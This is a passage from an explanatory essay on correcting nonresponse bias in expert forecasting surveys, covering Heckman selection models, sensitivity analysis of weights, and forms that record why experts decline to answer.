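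(40 × 13.5% − 20 × 15%) ÷ 20 = 12%

That leaves the 60% who would ignore even the high offer. The economist James Heckman's model, from the 1970s, assumes that each person has a hidden reluctance to reply, that reluctance follows a bell curve, and that forecasts on average rise or fall in proportion to it. The average among people who reply is then

average of replies = average of everyone + *c* × *λ*

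where *λ* is a known number that depends only on the response rate, and *c* measures how strongly opinion and willingness to reply go together. For a 20% response *λ* is 1.400, and for 40% it is 0.966. The two offers give two equations, which the organisers can solve: *c* is about 3.5, and the average of everyone is 10.2%.

Other assumptions fit the same replies equally well:

| Assumption about the 60% who ignored both offers | Average of all engineers |
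|---|---|
| They think like those whom the high offer brought in | 12.6% |
| Their forecasts follow Heckman's formula | 10.2% |
| Forecasts fall steadily from the most willing engineer to the least | 9.0% |

The calculation depends on the payment affecting replies but not opinions. A payment assigned at random meets this condition because it can't make anyone more sceptical about fusion. Suppose instead that the institute had made everyone the same offer, and that 20% of university engineers and 40% of company engineers had replied. The equations would give the same estimate, but company engineers might be more sceptical about fusion, in which case the 1.5-point difference would not be evidence of selection. Without a variable that affects replies but not opinions, the model has to estimate selection from the assumed shape of the bell curve.

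Myers and Tham used their incentives and reminders as this variable, and *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) later did the same with the same survey. The design was sound, but only 3.3% of the professors replied, so estimates for the other 96.7% depended on the formula.

This went badly in a Norwegian survey, even with random payments and a response rate near 50%. According to government records, 57% of adults had a job before the lockdown, compared with 65% of participants. Heckman's model raised the estimate to 83%. Nearly all the people whom money brought in had jobs, so the model treated most of those who stayed away as employed too, although many of them had probably never seen the invitation. Dutz and colleagues built a model that allows for both people who decline and people who never see the invitation, and its estimates were closer to the truth. But it assumes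 that people would give the same answer before and after a reminder. Dutz and colleagues note that this is reasonable for facts about the past, such as earnings, and less so for beliefs about the future.

Harris and colleagues' method did better on a reconstruction of the same survey. Its 95% interval contained the true figure for five of six measures, although a wide interval can easily do that.

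Another approach uses respondents' own signs of reluctance. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris, 2026) applies it to the 2024 American National Election Study, which asked people to rate the interview. The model treats those who disliked the interview most as the closest match to those who refused. With an assumed nonresponse rate of 65%, it raised the estimated share of people "not satisfied at all" with their lives from 2% to 15%. It found no significant selection for four of the eight questions, including one on the death penalty.

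The life-satisfaction result may be an artefact, since an unhappy person may give everything a low rating, including the interview. Lafférs and colleagues present it as an illustration of sensitivity, not as a new estimate. Expert surveys could still borrow the idea by asking at the end, "How worthwhile did you find these questions?" Respondents who found the questions silly but answered for the money are probably the best available guide to what people who declined because they found them silly would have said.

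### How strong the selection would have to be

Organisers who distrust all these corrections can instead calculate how much selection it would take to change their conclusion. A simple example is the earlier calculation that the median in AI Impacts' survey would fall below 5% if worried researchers replied about 1.4 times as often as others.

Hartman and Huang do this for weighted surveys. They imagine the ideal weights that the organisers would have used if they had known about the missing trait, and show that the error from not knowing it is

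error = *ρ* × (spread of answers) × (spread of weights) × √(*R*² ÷ (1 − *R*²))

The organisers can calculate each spread, which is a standard deviation. The other two quantities are unknown. *R*² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the organisers' mistake, and *ρ* is the correlation between that mistake and people's answers.

Suppose the fusion survey has a weighted average of 14%, and the institute wants to say that engineers put the chance above 10%. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points and the weights one of 0.5. An error of four points would overturn the claim, so *ρ* times the square root has to reach 0.4:

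| *R*² | Correlation needed to overturn the claim |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.20 |

These numbers mean little on their own, so Hartman and Huang compare them with the values for traits the organisers measured. The institute could leave employer out of its weights, calculate the resulting *R*² and *ρ*, and ask whether the missing trait could plausibly matter more than employer. The institute shouldn't make its claim if a missing trait half as important as employer would overturn it. If the trait would have to be five times as important, a critic should say what it might be.

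The comparison is only as informative as the measured traits. In expert surveys, employer, age and citations may all be weakly related to opinion, so an unmeasured trait could plausibly be several times as important. Scepticism about the whole exercise could easily be such a trait.

### Recording why people decline

All these methods treat a missing forecast as a blank, but organisers can also ask the person who leaves it. A form could offer four reasons, each of which calls for a different next step:

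| Reason the expert gives | What the form asks next | How the organisers use it |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no time" | Whether they would answer this one question later | Treat the expert like similar respondents, after checking with a follow-up |
| "I cannot say" | The lowest and highest probability they would find reasonable | Put the range into the worst-case bounds in place of 0% to 100% |
| "The question is ill-posed" | What is wrong with it, and then the direction question below | Report the number of objectors beside the average |
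| "I am not allowed to say" | Nothing, since even a hint might break the rule | Report the number, and leave the gap open |

The direction question asks whether the expert would put the chance above or below some figure, such as 10%. The answers can show which side of that figure the whole group's median is on, even if the experts who declined to forecast never state a probability. Suppose that 32 of 40 participants give a forecast and 17 of them say 10% or more, so the reported median is at least 10%. If seven of the eight who declined answer "below" and one answers "above", then 22 of the 40 are below 10%, and so is the median of the whole group.

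They should choose the figure in advance, near where they expect the middle to be, because the answers will add little if nearly everyone is on one side of it. Strict followers of Keynes will decline this question too, and the form should include an option to do so.

The largest survey of philosophers already separates some kinds of refusal. PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* lists different options for philosophers who find a question unclear, think there is no fact of the matter, don't know the subject well enough, or are undecided. Skipped questions get their own code. But the published results can lose this detail. On whether a priori knowledge exists (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience), PhilPapers' *Survey Results* leave out the 36 people who skipped the question or didn't know the subject, and put about 9% of the rest under "Other", without separating those who were undecided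 from those who rejected the question.

Codes inside a questionnaire also miss anyone who rejects the whole survey. After its first survey, in 2009, PhilPapers received many emails from nonrespondents who thought a survey of philosophical opinion was misguided or silly. Its organisers took this as a sign that the attitude was common among philosophers. To count such people, survey organisers could list the four reasons in the invitation as links that record an answer with one click. They would probably get few answers, since AI Impacts' link for people who declined its 2024 survey drew only twelve explanations.

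No published experiment seems to have tested these codes, or the direction question, on expert forecasters. PhilPapers gave all its respondents much the same options, so its results can't show how many would have answered if the form had offered fewer ways to avoid answering. Schuman and Presser's experiments suggest that the codes could lose many forecasts, since about a fifth of the public moved to "don't know" when the form offered it. An organiser could reduce that risk by asking for the number first and showing the reasons only to people who try to leave the box empty. Giving this form to a random half of the experts, and an ordinary one to the rest, would show how many forecasts are lost to the codes and how many blanks the codes explain.
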